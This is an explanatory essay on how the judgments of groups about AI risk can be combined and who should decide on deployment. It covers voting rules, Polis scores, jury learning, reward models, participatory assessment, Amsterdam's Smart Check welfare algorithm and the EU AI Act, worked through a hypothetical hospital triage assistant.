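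The factual step also involves value judgments about which injuries count as serious and how much evidence of a fault to require. If an engineering team makes those judgments alone, it settles part of the question that the hospital meant everyone to decide.

Spurious unanimity can also occur when everyone agrees on the facts. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants the first result and puts up with the second, while the other group does the reverse. No forecast could change the fact that they support the bridge for opposite reasons.

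These objections are good reasons to doubt that a risk estimate is purely factual, but separating facts from values can still help. A panel can estimate how many patients will wait more than four hours even if nobody can say exactly where the facts end and the values begin. The nurses can also list the forecasts behind their -1, so the panel can check them before anyone combines the values. The separation would be incomplete, but the hospital would know that the managers and nurses disagreed about both what the tool would do and whether staff cuts were good.

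### Leaving some questions open

A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions unanswered. List and Pettit describe a rule that accepts a statement only if more than (*k* - 1)/*k* of the members support it, where *k* is the number of connected questions. With the three questions about likelihood, seriousness and withholding, support must be above two thirds. A panel of 30 would need at least 21 votes. The three parties in the table would have to be unanimous, and they aren't on any of the questions, so they would decide nothing. With ten connected questions, support must be above 90%. List and Pettit warn that requiring such broad agreement may leave a group in "suspended animation".

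Treating hard comparisons as ties doesn't help much with Arrow's theorem either. If a group may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet still prefer A to C, some rules meet Arrow's other conditions. But under every such rule, some set of members can impose any preference they all share, and each of those members can veto a preference they oppose. If the developer, the hospital and the patients all belonged to that set, any one of them could stop the group from ranking one fault above another.

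The group can leave its beliefs unsettled as well. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that keeps a set of probabilities, all of them weighted averages of its members' beliefs, instead of choosing one. The managers and the nurses could keep every chance of staff cuts from 20% to 80% and buy the tool only if it showed a gain at every probability in that range. With equal weight on both sides' values, the tool loses 0.1 at every probability, so they could reject it without agreeing on a forecast. If the managers' values had three quarters of the weight, the result would range from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 0.2, and the group would have no answer.

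When the group reaches no decision, the hospital still has to choose whether to use the triage assistant. If the rule is to leave things as they are, a new assistant stays off and one already in use stays on, even if the parties' judgments are the same in both cases. A developer who expects deadlock therefore has a reason to get the assistant running before anyone consults the patients.

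## Can voting rules rank AI risks across groups?

No voting rule meets every reasonable condition, but people with limited time and money still have to decide which risks to deal with first. Some organisations have put such questions to a public vote.

### A public vote on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports an early attempt to rank AI risks by vote. Over two weeks in June 2023, the project asked 1,000 Americans what they most wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The sample matched census figures for age, gender, income and region. The website All Our Ideas showed participants two statements at a time, and they chose the one they preferred. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the vote, and participants added the other 44. Each statement's priority score came from its ratio of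 wins to losses. The table paraphrases some of the highest- and lowest-scoring statements.

| What participants wanted to make sure of | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People understand AI and do not rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
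| AI is regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI runs wild, without regulations | 20 |

The project concluded that Americans want regulation, and that they care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The first conclusion is convincing, although the low score for treating AI like nuclear weapons suggests that many participants wanted something milder. The second is weaker. Someone who fears fraud may vote for regulation because it would cover fraud, and a general statement, such as the one about helping people, is easier to prefer than a narrow one.

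The project also reported that people were worried about overreliance on AI. But the winning statement combined overreliance with a wish for people to understand AI, and the votes can't show which part people liked. When the project sorted the statements into 15 categories, the category about AI's effects on thinking skills ranked only twelfth.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. Six participants discussed them with the company, and one compared AI's effect on thinking to the way satellite navigation has weakened people's memory for routes. The project then made six recommendations, including tests for overreliance and more data on how people use AI. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and promised to support research in line with the recommendations, but did not commit to a particular test or date.

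### The group-aware score

The priority scores cover the whole sample, so a statement could score well because one large group liked it. Polis, another online platform, identifies statements that different groups support. Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute used it with about a thousand people in an OpenAI-funded pilot study on priorities for governing AI.

Polis users vote on short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and the software puts people who vote alike into the same group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis then scores a statement. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees:

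estimated agreement = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If a group's only vote is in favour, its estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. The statement's score is the product of all the groups' estimates.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements about the triage assistant, and the software finds one group of 800 and another of 200:

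| | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

X's group-aware score is 721/802 × 41/202. X wins a plain majority count, but Y has the higher group-aware score. If X is a proposal that the assistant rank patients without a nurse's check, and the smaller group consists mostly of people who need an interpreter, using the group-aware score protects them from a change that suits most other patients.

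That protection lets a group block a statement, but it does much less for a group that wants to add a risk to the list. Suppose 95% of the smaller group want the hospital to deal with language errors first, but only 25% of the larger group agree. The statement gets 39% agreement overall and a group-aware score of about 0.24, so it loses to Y under both rules. This would happen even if language errors could kill members of the smaller group and Y concerned a minor inconvenience, because an "agree" vote doesn't record how bad the harm would be. *AI Harmonics* (2025) instead ranks harms using annotators' judgments of severity, but a ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another.

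The score also depends on which groups the software finds, as the Computational Democracy Project warns. People who need an interpreter might vote like everyone else on most statements, and their votes would then give the software no basis for putting them in a separate group.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises Polis for relying on a single division into groups. It also shows that, because Polis multiplies the groups' rates of support, it favours equal numbers of supporters from each group over equal rates of support. For example, 60 people might support a statement across two groups of 70 and 30. If they make up 60% of each group, the product is 0.36. If 30 come from each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the product rises to 0.43.

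Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its lowest rate of support in any group, which would favour the even split by 60% to 43%. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses the same rule to select responses for drafting policies. But the rule would not help the people worried about language errors either, since their statement would score 25% and Y would score 60%.

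Blair and colleagues propose using every statement to divide the participants into supporters and opponents. They measure how well a given statement does on both sides of each division, then average the results. This method could detect a division that Polis misses, but with 100 statements, each division would count for only 1% of the average.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the group-aware score to choose principles for training a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans cast 38,252 votes, and Polis divided them into two groups. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, a cut-off that gave them as many ideas as Anthropic's existing principles contained. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the existing principles and did about equally well on tests of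 language and mathematics.

The cut-off excluded a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across both groups. The researchers left the model to handle conflicts between the principles they kept. A hospital that ranked risks this way could leave out the ones its staff and patients most needed to discuss.

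### Choosing whose judgments count

Some systems for combining judgments of harm use a simple majority. *ECHO* (2025) asks crowd workers and a language model which harms might follow from short scenarios, and keeps those that at least half of the annotators chose, or the most popular ones if none has a clear majority. A harm that 40% of people noticed can therefore be dropped, even though the exercise may depend on noticing unusual harms.

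In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person building a system decide whose judgments count. Their example is detecting toxic online comments. They trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people, to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would judge a new comment. The builder chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and political views. The software draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

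A jury of this kind makes the weights visible. Suppose the model predicts that women would rate a comment 1.8 and men would rate it 0.6, and the software labels a comment toxic if its average rating is above 1. With a jury of eight men and four women, the average is 1.0, so the comment passes. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.1, and the software labels the comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which shows how much the result depends on who is on the jury.

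In one study, 18 moderators of online communities were asked to choose juries, and the choices of 16 could be analysed. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Predicting individuals' ratings also reduced errors, especially for groups whose ratings the usual method predicted poorly. The average error fell from 1.12 points to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

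The method can't determine which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues think builders have a responsibility to choose the jury openly, and describe the method as progress when someone with good intentions uses it. A company that wanted to remove fewer comments could try different juries until it found a lenient one. The jurors are also only predictions based on past ratings, so, like the simulated experts in a Delphi panel, they can't replace real patients.

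### Human feedback as a vote

AI companies already combine many people's judgments of harm when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better or less harmful one. A "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Even when people disagree, the reward model gives each answer a single score.

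Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose openly whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
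| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B wins. If the options were three AI risks, any of them could rank first, depending on the rule.

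Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the same answers, combining their rankings with a voting rule chosen in advance, and training the reward model on the result. Another of their proposals is to predict how a representative population would rate each answer, then combine the predicted ratings.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a standard reward model, given unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. Answers that most people find acceptable therefore tend to beat those that some love and others hate. This may be sensible for everyday questions, but if an answer would seriously harm 5% of people, their objections can lower its score by at most five percentage points, the same as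 if they mildly disliked it.

Some developers reduce the influence of minorities further by recording only which answer the majority preferred. A 51 to 49 split then has the same effect on the reward model as a unanimous choice.

### Who writes the options

The 2023 vote on AI risks also scored statements by how often they beat others. Under this rule, adding a near-copy of an option can change the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 people think job losses are a more urgent risk than fraud. Job losses win 60% of their comparisons and fraud wins 40%. The organisers then split fraud into "scams using faked voices" and "scams using faked videos", and everyone considers faked voices slightly more urgent. Job losses still win 60%. Faked voices win 40% of comparisons with job losses and 100% with faked videos. Their average is 70%, which moves them into first place although nobody's opinion has changed.

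Conitzer and colleagues recommend rules that are immune to this problem, which they consider likely with chatbot answers because these are often nearly identical. It can also occur with risks. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates before its vote, but kept one statement about AI spreading misinformation and another about its use for disinformation. The first ranked 8th and the second 35th. The gap may reflect a difference in meaning, since only disinformation has to be deliberate, but it may also reflect the wording.

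Organisers can exclude options as well. The project's moderators removed statements they considered impossible to act on, including one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. This kept the vote practical but left no way to vote against AI altogether. A hospital could make the same mistake by asking patients to rank the triage assistant's faults without asking whether the hospital should use it.

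Letting participants write options helps. They wrote only a third of the statements in the 2023 vote, but those included all of the top five. In a later exercise on chatbot behaviour, OpenAI had people rank four ready-made answers to each question and compared their choices with its own written rules. According to a related OpenAI post, participants also rated six supplied criteria and could add their own, but nobody else saw the additions, so if one person noticed an overlooked harm, the others couldn't support it.

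Language models can now write the options. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) presents PROSE, a system that uses participants' written comments to produce a short list of statements meant to represent them proportionally. The method isn't specific to risk, but it could help a group whose concern would lose a vote for first place. In a proportional list of five statements, a group making up a fifth of the participants could expect about one. If people who need an interpreter make up 5% of patients, the list would need about twenty statements for them to expect one. PROSE relies on a language model to predict who would support each statement, so the hospital would have to check with patients that the list reflected their views.

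### Who votes, and how honestly

A sample can match the population and still include very few of the people most at risk. If a harm affects 1% of Americans, a representative sample of 1,000 will include about ten people affected by it. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without screening had produced poor data, but AI can affect those people too. Jury learning can give a small group more seats, but it needs enough real raters from that group to learn from. One test of Gordon and colleagues' model included only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

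People may also vote dishonestly to get the result they want. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who would rate an answer 3 out of 10 but expects two others to rate it 6. An honest vote gives an average of 5, while a vote of 0 lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 that person wants. A developer could do the same when rating the severity of a harm.

Group-aware scores give organised voters another way to influence the ranking. In the earlier example, if 80 people in the smaller group switched from supporting Y to opposing it, Y's score would fall from 0.36 to 0.12, below X's. If 80 people in the larger group switched, Y's score would fall only to 0.30. Organisers of online votes also have to guard against people who open several accounts.

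The dishonest rating of 0 would not change the median, which would still be 6. But, as with probabilities, the median would also hide how alarmed an honest outlier was.

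## Does involving affected people in risk assessment change the result?

In participatory risk assessment, affected people help to define, estimate or evaluate the risks. This can give them a chance to ask for a new test or find out why the last one left them out. A public vote doesn't give them that chance, because it only shows which statements people prefer. In Amsterdam, participation changed the design of an AI system for screening welfare applications, but the city still tried the system on real applicants.

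### Analysis and deliberation

The approach owes much to *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee objected to the habit of letting specialists finish a risk analysis before anyone else discussed it. It wanted analysis, meaning systematic work with data, to alternate with deliberation, in which specialists, officials and affected people talk as equals. During deliberation, the group sets the questions and chooses assumptions where data are missing. It may then change its questions in light of the results of the analysis.

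The committee distinguished between getting the science right and getting the right science. For example, a hospital could measure precisely how often its triage assistant misranks patients who speak fluent English without learning how often it misranks patients who need an interpreter.

The committee argued that organisations should assume affected people will take part in every step, and that anyone who wants to leave them out should have to justify it. Representatives can speak for a larger group, and some will need money for their time, travel or technical advice. For routine decisions, such as small pollution permits, an agency can use a standard procedure if affected people help to design it and the agency reviews it periodically. The committee saw deliberation as a way to understand a risk before anyone acts on it, so taking part did not give people the right to make the final decision.

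### The steps for an AI system

For the triage assistant, the hospital would first decide whom to invite. Obvious choices would be carers, night nurses, people who need an interpreter, and patients who have waited a long time in the emergency department. They should meet before the developer chooses its tests, because afterwards they can do little more than comment on the results.

The hospital would then tell patients what they may decide. They could help decide which harms and groups the assessment covers and whether it considers going without the assistant. They could judge how severe a harm is, such as a night spent afraid and untreated, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Estimating how often the assistant fails requires test data, but patients can still challenge the assumptions behind the estimate.

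Risk assessments should include harms that nobody can measure, because leaving them out suggests that the risk is zero. New York City requires companies to audit automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not by disability. According to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at a workshop that advocates who asked why were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

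A written record would show what happened to each concern. The hospital's might include these invented entries:

| Concern | Kind of judgment | Who must answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant may misunderstand people who speak through an interpreter | Scope | Developer | Will test 500 interpreted conversations before the trial |
| Hours of untreated pain are a serious harm, even if the patient recovers | Severity | Hospital's safety lead | Will count them as a serious injury |
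| Patients cannot refuse to have the assistant rank them | Acceptability | Hospital's chief executive | Rejected, with written reasons |

Recording what kind of judgment each concern involves helps the hospital answer it appropriately. The hospital can answer the first concern with test results, but a low error rate would not resolve the third. Naming the person who must reply makes it harder for the hospital to thank the patients without acting on their concerns.

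### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening of welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project, which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated together. At the time, city staff read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people while catching more of the applications that contained errors.

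The city built the model itself, so it was both developer and deployer. The model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Officials expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

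The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, disagreed with the plan. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from groups that represented them. City staff first presented the plan in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research on the city, lists three objections. The council thought that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud was discriminatory. It thought that using so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

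The developers removed age and some other variables, then carried on. Two months after the council's letter, they tested the model on recent applications and found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

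| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Those whom the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the first two measures but against Dutch nationals by the third, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. When groups differ in how many of their applications need investigating, no adjustment can remove all these gaps at once. The city chose to equalise the first measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is a judgment about which unfairness matters most, and people who have been investigated have as good a claim to make it as a data scientist.

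To correct the bias, the developers changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from each group. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

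In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed to end the project the following April.

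Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on accuracy. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications.

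The accounts of bias may conflict less than they appear to. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The city could therefore have found a worrying gap without being able to tell whether the model discriminated.

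### What the objectors got right

The first test soon showed that the Participation Council was right about the serious danger of bias. But the city also found bias in the old process, in which caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. Stopping Smart Check returned applicants to that system, so the pilot's results alone don't show that they were better off without the model.

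The council also objected that the city should not process so many people's data to catch so few, and a fairer model would not have answered that objection. If 3% of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants will flag 24 people correctly and about 49 wrongly. Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% figure understates how useful it might have been.

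The test results were the immediate reason the project ended. The council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, but the city went on to build, correct and launch the model. The results alone did not decide the outcome, because Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the project saw the same figures and wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with such bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

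Objections probably helped to make that bias politically unacceptable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also recommended ending the project earlier that month. A national scandal also played a part. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021. It is impossible to say how much the Participation Council added to this pressure, but its clearest effect was on the list of variables.

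### What AI teams do in practice

Amsterdam consulted affected people much more than most AI developers seem to. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with commercial AI developers' practices. The study surveyed 130 practitioners about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift some decision-making power towards affected people, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks better.

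The practitioners mostly had other reasons. The most common was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. The people they consulted were mainly those who would use or buy the product:

| Group | System affects them | Team involved them |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
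| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At most about one in seven teams whose systems affected the public had involved the public. Kallina and colleagues also found no clear sign that teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. For example, a developer may know that its software will affect patients but consult only the hospital that pays for it.

Teams also tended to consult outsiders late, when the product's purpose was already fixed. They mostly had them try a prototype (42%) or test the product's usability (41%). None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about possible bad publicity. Consultation also risked producing answers managers did not want.

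Kallina and colleagues recruited most of the survey participants through a paid research platform and the rest through their own online networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The interviewees volunteered to discuss the subject and were probably more interested in consultation than their colleagues, which makes their accounts more discouraging. Experts at the 2024 workshop had a similar impression. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that frontline workers and community members rarely have real influence over how developers measure an AI system's performance, even when they take part.

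### What European rules require

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It would cover a city with a system like Smart Check, and a public hospital with a triage assistant, since the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk. A private company that screens job applicants would generally be exempt, although the Act counts hiring software as high-risk too.

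The EU AI Act (2024) requires the assessment to describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms they face. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult anyone in those groups. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, states that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected people, but a recital creates no duty. Amsterdam therefore did more than the Act would have required when it presented its plans to the Participation Council.

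The Article 27 duty was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates for high-risk systems were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to Article 27, because the later one is for AI in regulated products such as machinery, which the article doesn't cover.

ECNL's *AI Omnibus* reports that some companies had wanted to abolish the assessment altogether. It survived, but deployers may now refer to the data protection assessment they already have to make instead of repeating its contents. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could become a shortcut that reduces fundamental rights to data protection. However, data protection law has the stricter rule on consultation. It tells organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use, or of their representatives,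 "where appropriate", which leaves organisations plenty of room to decide against it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, goes further in its advice. In November 2024 it adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of the method's four main parts is a process for engaging stakeholders, including people the system may affect, to learn about possible harms and check whether the proposed safeguards would work. But HUDERIA is guidance and has no legal force. The Council's related treaty on AI binds countries that ratify it once it is in force, but asks them to consider affected people's perspectives only where appropriate.

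### Quality, cost and influence

The best evidence that involving people without technical training does not make decisions worse comes from environmental policy. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) reviewed 239 American cases, such as cleaning up polluted land and choosing sites for industrial plants. About two thirds of the 172 cases with enough information to score rated high for outcome quality. In 49 of 58 cases, participants added information that officials would otherwise have lacked, and in 29 of 35 they offered innovative ideas. At a former nuclear weapons plant in Fernald, Ohio, the US Department of Energy credited a citizens' group with a clean-up plan that saved more than $2 billion.

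The results are encouraging, but they don't show what would have happened without participation. Researchers scored published case studies, often relying on the opinions of participants or of the people who wrote the studies, and successful projects may be more likely to get written up. Beierle checked for this bias and concluded it had little effect on the main findings. Many participants were also not typical members of the public. In roughly 40% of the cases with data, most of them had significant technical knowledge or experience of the issue, while they had little in only about 15%.

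The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concluded that participation improves decisions when agencies do it properly. That condition makes the conclusion hard to disprove, because any failure can be blamed on poor execution.

Participation also takes time and money, and people who benefit from delay can keep asking for more discussion. *Understanding Risk* acknowledges both problems but argues that leaving out an important concern often leads to lawsuits and repeated work. Smart Check cost the city about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Stopping in March 2022 would have saved some of that, although the city might then never have checked its caseworkers for bias. The advice in *Understanding Risk* to match the effort to the decision seems sensible, since a hospital needs less consultation for software that orders bandages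 than for software that ranks patients.

Participants may not represent the people they speak for. The Participation Council's handful of members spoke for about 35,000 welfare recipients, and de Koning thought the group had "too much emotion" ever to support the plan. Some recipients might have welcomed a system that promised fewer investigations. The problem in Amsterdam was wider than the Council. Wagemakers and Hielkema (2022), in *Rekenkamer kritisch*, reported that the city's audit office had found officials strikingly often consulting organisations instead of residents.

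Organised advocates still have an advantage over a random sample, because they have usually seen many cases and can follow a technical presentation. A city can use both. The council could have found the problems, and a survey or a Polis-style online vote could have shown how many recipients agreed with it.

The most serious objection is that consultation may change nothing, and it can even do harm if it lets an organisation advertise its openness while ignoring what it hears. FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the 2008 report's view that such use of participation is "counterproductive in the long run", and that agencies must commit to letting the process inform what they do. Empty consultation would be easier to spot if organisations told participants beforehand what they could still change and answered every concern in writing. Neither step would have given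 the Participation Council the power to stop Smart Check, and better consultation can't settle whether affected people should have that authority.

### Simulated stakeholders

Language models can be used to simulate both experts and affected people. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list people with a stake in three imagined systems, such as surgeons, nurses, patients and relatives for a medical diagnosis assistant. They wrote a short description of each role, such as "surgeons using" the assistant, and reworded it in six ways. For each description, a risk assessment tool that runs on a language model then picked the risks that applied from a standard list.

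The researchers counted a risk for a role only if the tool listed it for every wording that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict when a risk counted for one role but not another. The eight roles for fraud detection conflicted on 20 of 30 risks (66%), the nine for a self-driving vehicle on 14 of 25 (56%), and the nine for medical diagnosis on 10 of 47 (21%).

These figures are not evidence of how often real people disagree, because no patients, surgeons or bank customers took part in the study. Like the simulated experts in a Delphi panel, the roles were not based on real people's experience. Each role had only a one-line description and a single set of risks, whereas real patients also disagree with one another.

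The method can also turn small inconsistencies in the tool into apparent conflicts. Suppose nine roles faced the same risk, and the tool named it 99% of the time for each of six wordings, with independent errors. Each role would keep the risk about 94% of the time, but all nine would keep it only about 58% of the time. The study would therefore count a conflict on 42% of such risks, twice the rate it found for medical diagnosis. Running the same role nine times would show how much of the measured conflict comes from these inconsistencies.

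Simulated roles can still help a hospital prepare. Yadav and colleagues' system also gives reasons for each judgment. One role might dismiss a risk because a human checks every decision, while another flags it despite the check. A hospital could ask real patients and nurses about that disagreement. It could also ask them to list their own concerns before they see the simulated ones, then count how many the software had missed.

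## Whose judgment should decide whether a system is deployed?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check but had no power to stop it, and the hospital's patients' panel may be in the same position. The developer's risk estimate of 1% and the hospital's of 3% are both under the 5% limit, so the triage assistant will be deployed if either of them has the final say. The patients, who estimate 20%, would block it. A party might claim the final say because it knows the most, bears the risk, will have to answer for any harm, or was given the job by voters.

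### Those who know most

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that ordinary people know little about risks, react to them emotionally and misjudge probabilities, so they demand regulation that cost-benefit analysis would not support. He described the book as "a plea for a large role for technocrats" (quoted in Shrader-Frechette's 2003 review). The American judge Stephen Breyer had made a similar case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), where he proposed that a small group of expert civil servants set priorities across government agencies.

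Their worry is realistic for a hospital, where a panel that puts the risk at 20% because of one frightening news story could keep a useful assistant switched off. Patients who then got worse in a long queue would never know that the assistant might have helped them.

In the same review, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shrader-Frechette objects that Sunstein has to show both that the public is wrong about risks and that experts are right. Shrader-Frechette's earlier book, *Risk and Rationality* (1991), lists some of the experts' failures. Experts once said it was harmless to X-ray feet for shoe sizes, to irradiate enlarged tonsils and to watch atomic bomb tests from close range. They also tend to overlook how separate safeguards can fail together. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a simple fire damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems. In triage, the assistant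 and the nurses could fail together on a busy night, because the assistant would get more unusual cases and the nurses would have less time to check its rankings.

A list of failures doesn't show how often experts are right, or that lay people would have done better. But even if experts are the best judges available, the chance that they are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk for a lay person, as Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Suppose a patient is 90% sure that the developer's risk estimate of 1% is right, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer has missed something and the true risk is 30%. The patient's estimate should then be 3.9%, with 3 percentage points coming from the possible mistake.

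Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to Sunstein's later proposal to give decisions about risk to experts shielded from politics. They think he ignores how far people's cultural outlook shapes what they fear. If they are right, some apparent errors about risk partly reflect views about how people should live, though a forecast can still be false whatever outlook lies behind it. Christiansen and Hallsson describe a tension between respecting what people want and basing policy on the best science.

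Separating the forecast from the value judgment eases that tension a little, because expertise is a reason to let someone make the forecast but not to let them decide whether shorter queues are worth the injuries.

### Those who bear the risk

Hansson holds that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others, but that good enough reasons can override it. He tests a series of rules to find those reasons.

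A rule that allows any risk that brings a greater benefit would let a hospital injure some patients for the convenience of others. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, any resident could ban cars, because strangers' driving endangers her and does nothing for her. People can avoid this problem by exchanging risks, so that she accepts the danger from their driving in return for their accepting the danger from hers. The exchange can also be indirect, as when a family lives beside a factory whose product it never buys but uses goods from another factory that pollutes someone else's air.

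But a society could meet this condition and still put most of the danger on one class of workers, as long as those workers were slightly better off than they would be outside it. Hansson therefore requires the whole system of risk-taking to be fair, as well as to benefit each person at risk.

The triage assistant might pass this test for most patients, who would wait less. It would probably fail for patients who need an interpreter if they bore most of the danger and waited as long as before, though having a nurse check every interpreted case could help. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and somebody still has to judge what is fair. But under the rule, the hospital could not justify a 4% risk just by calling it small. It would need a reason for exposing this particular patient to that risk.

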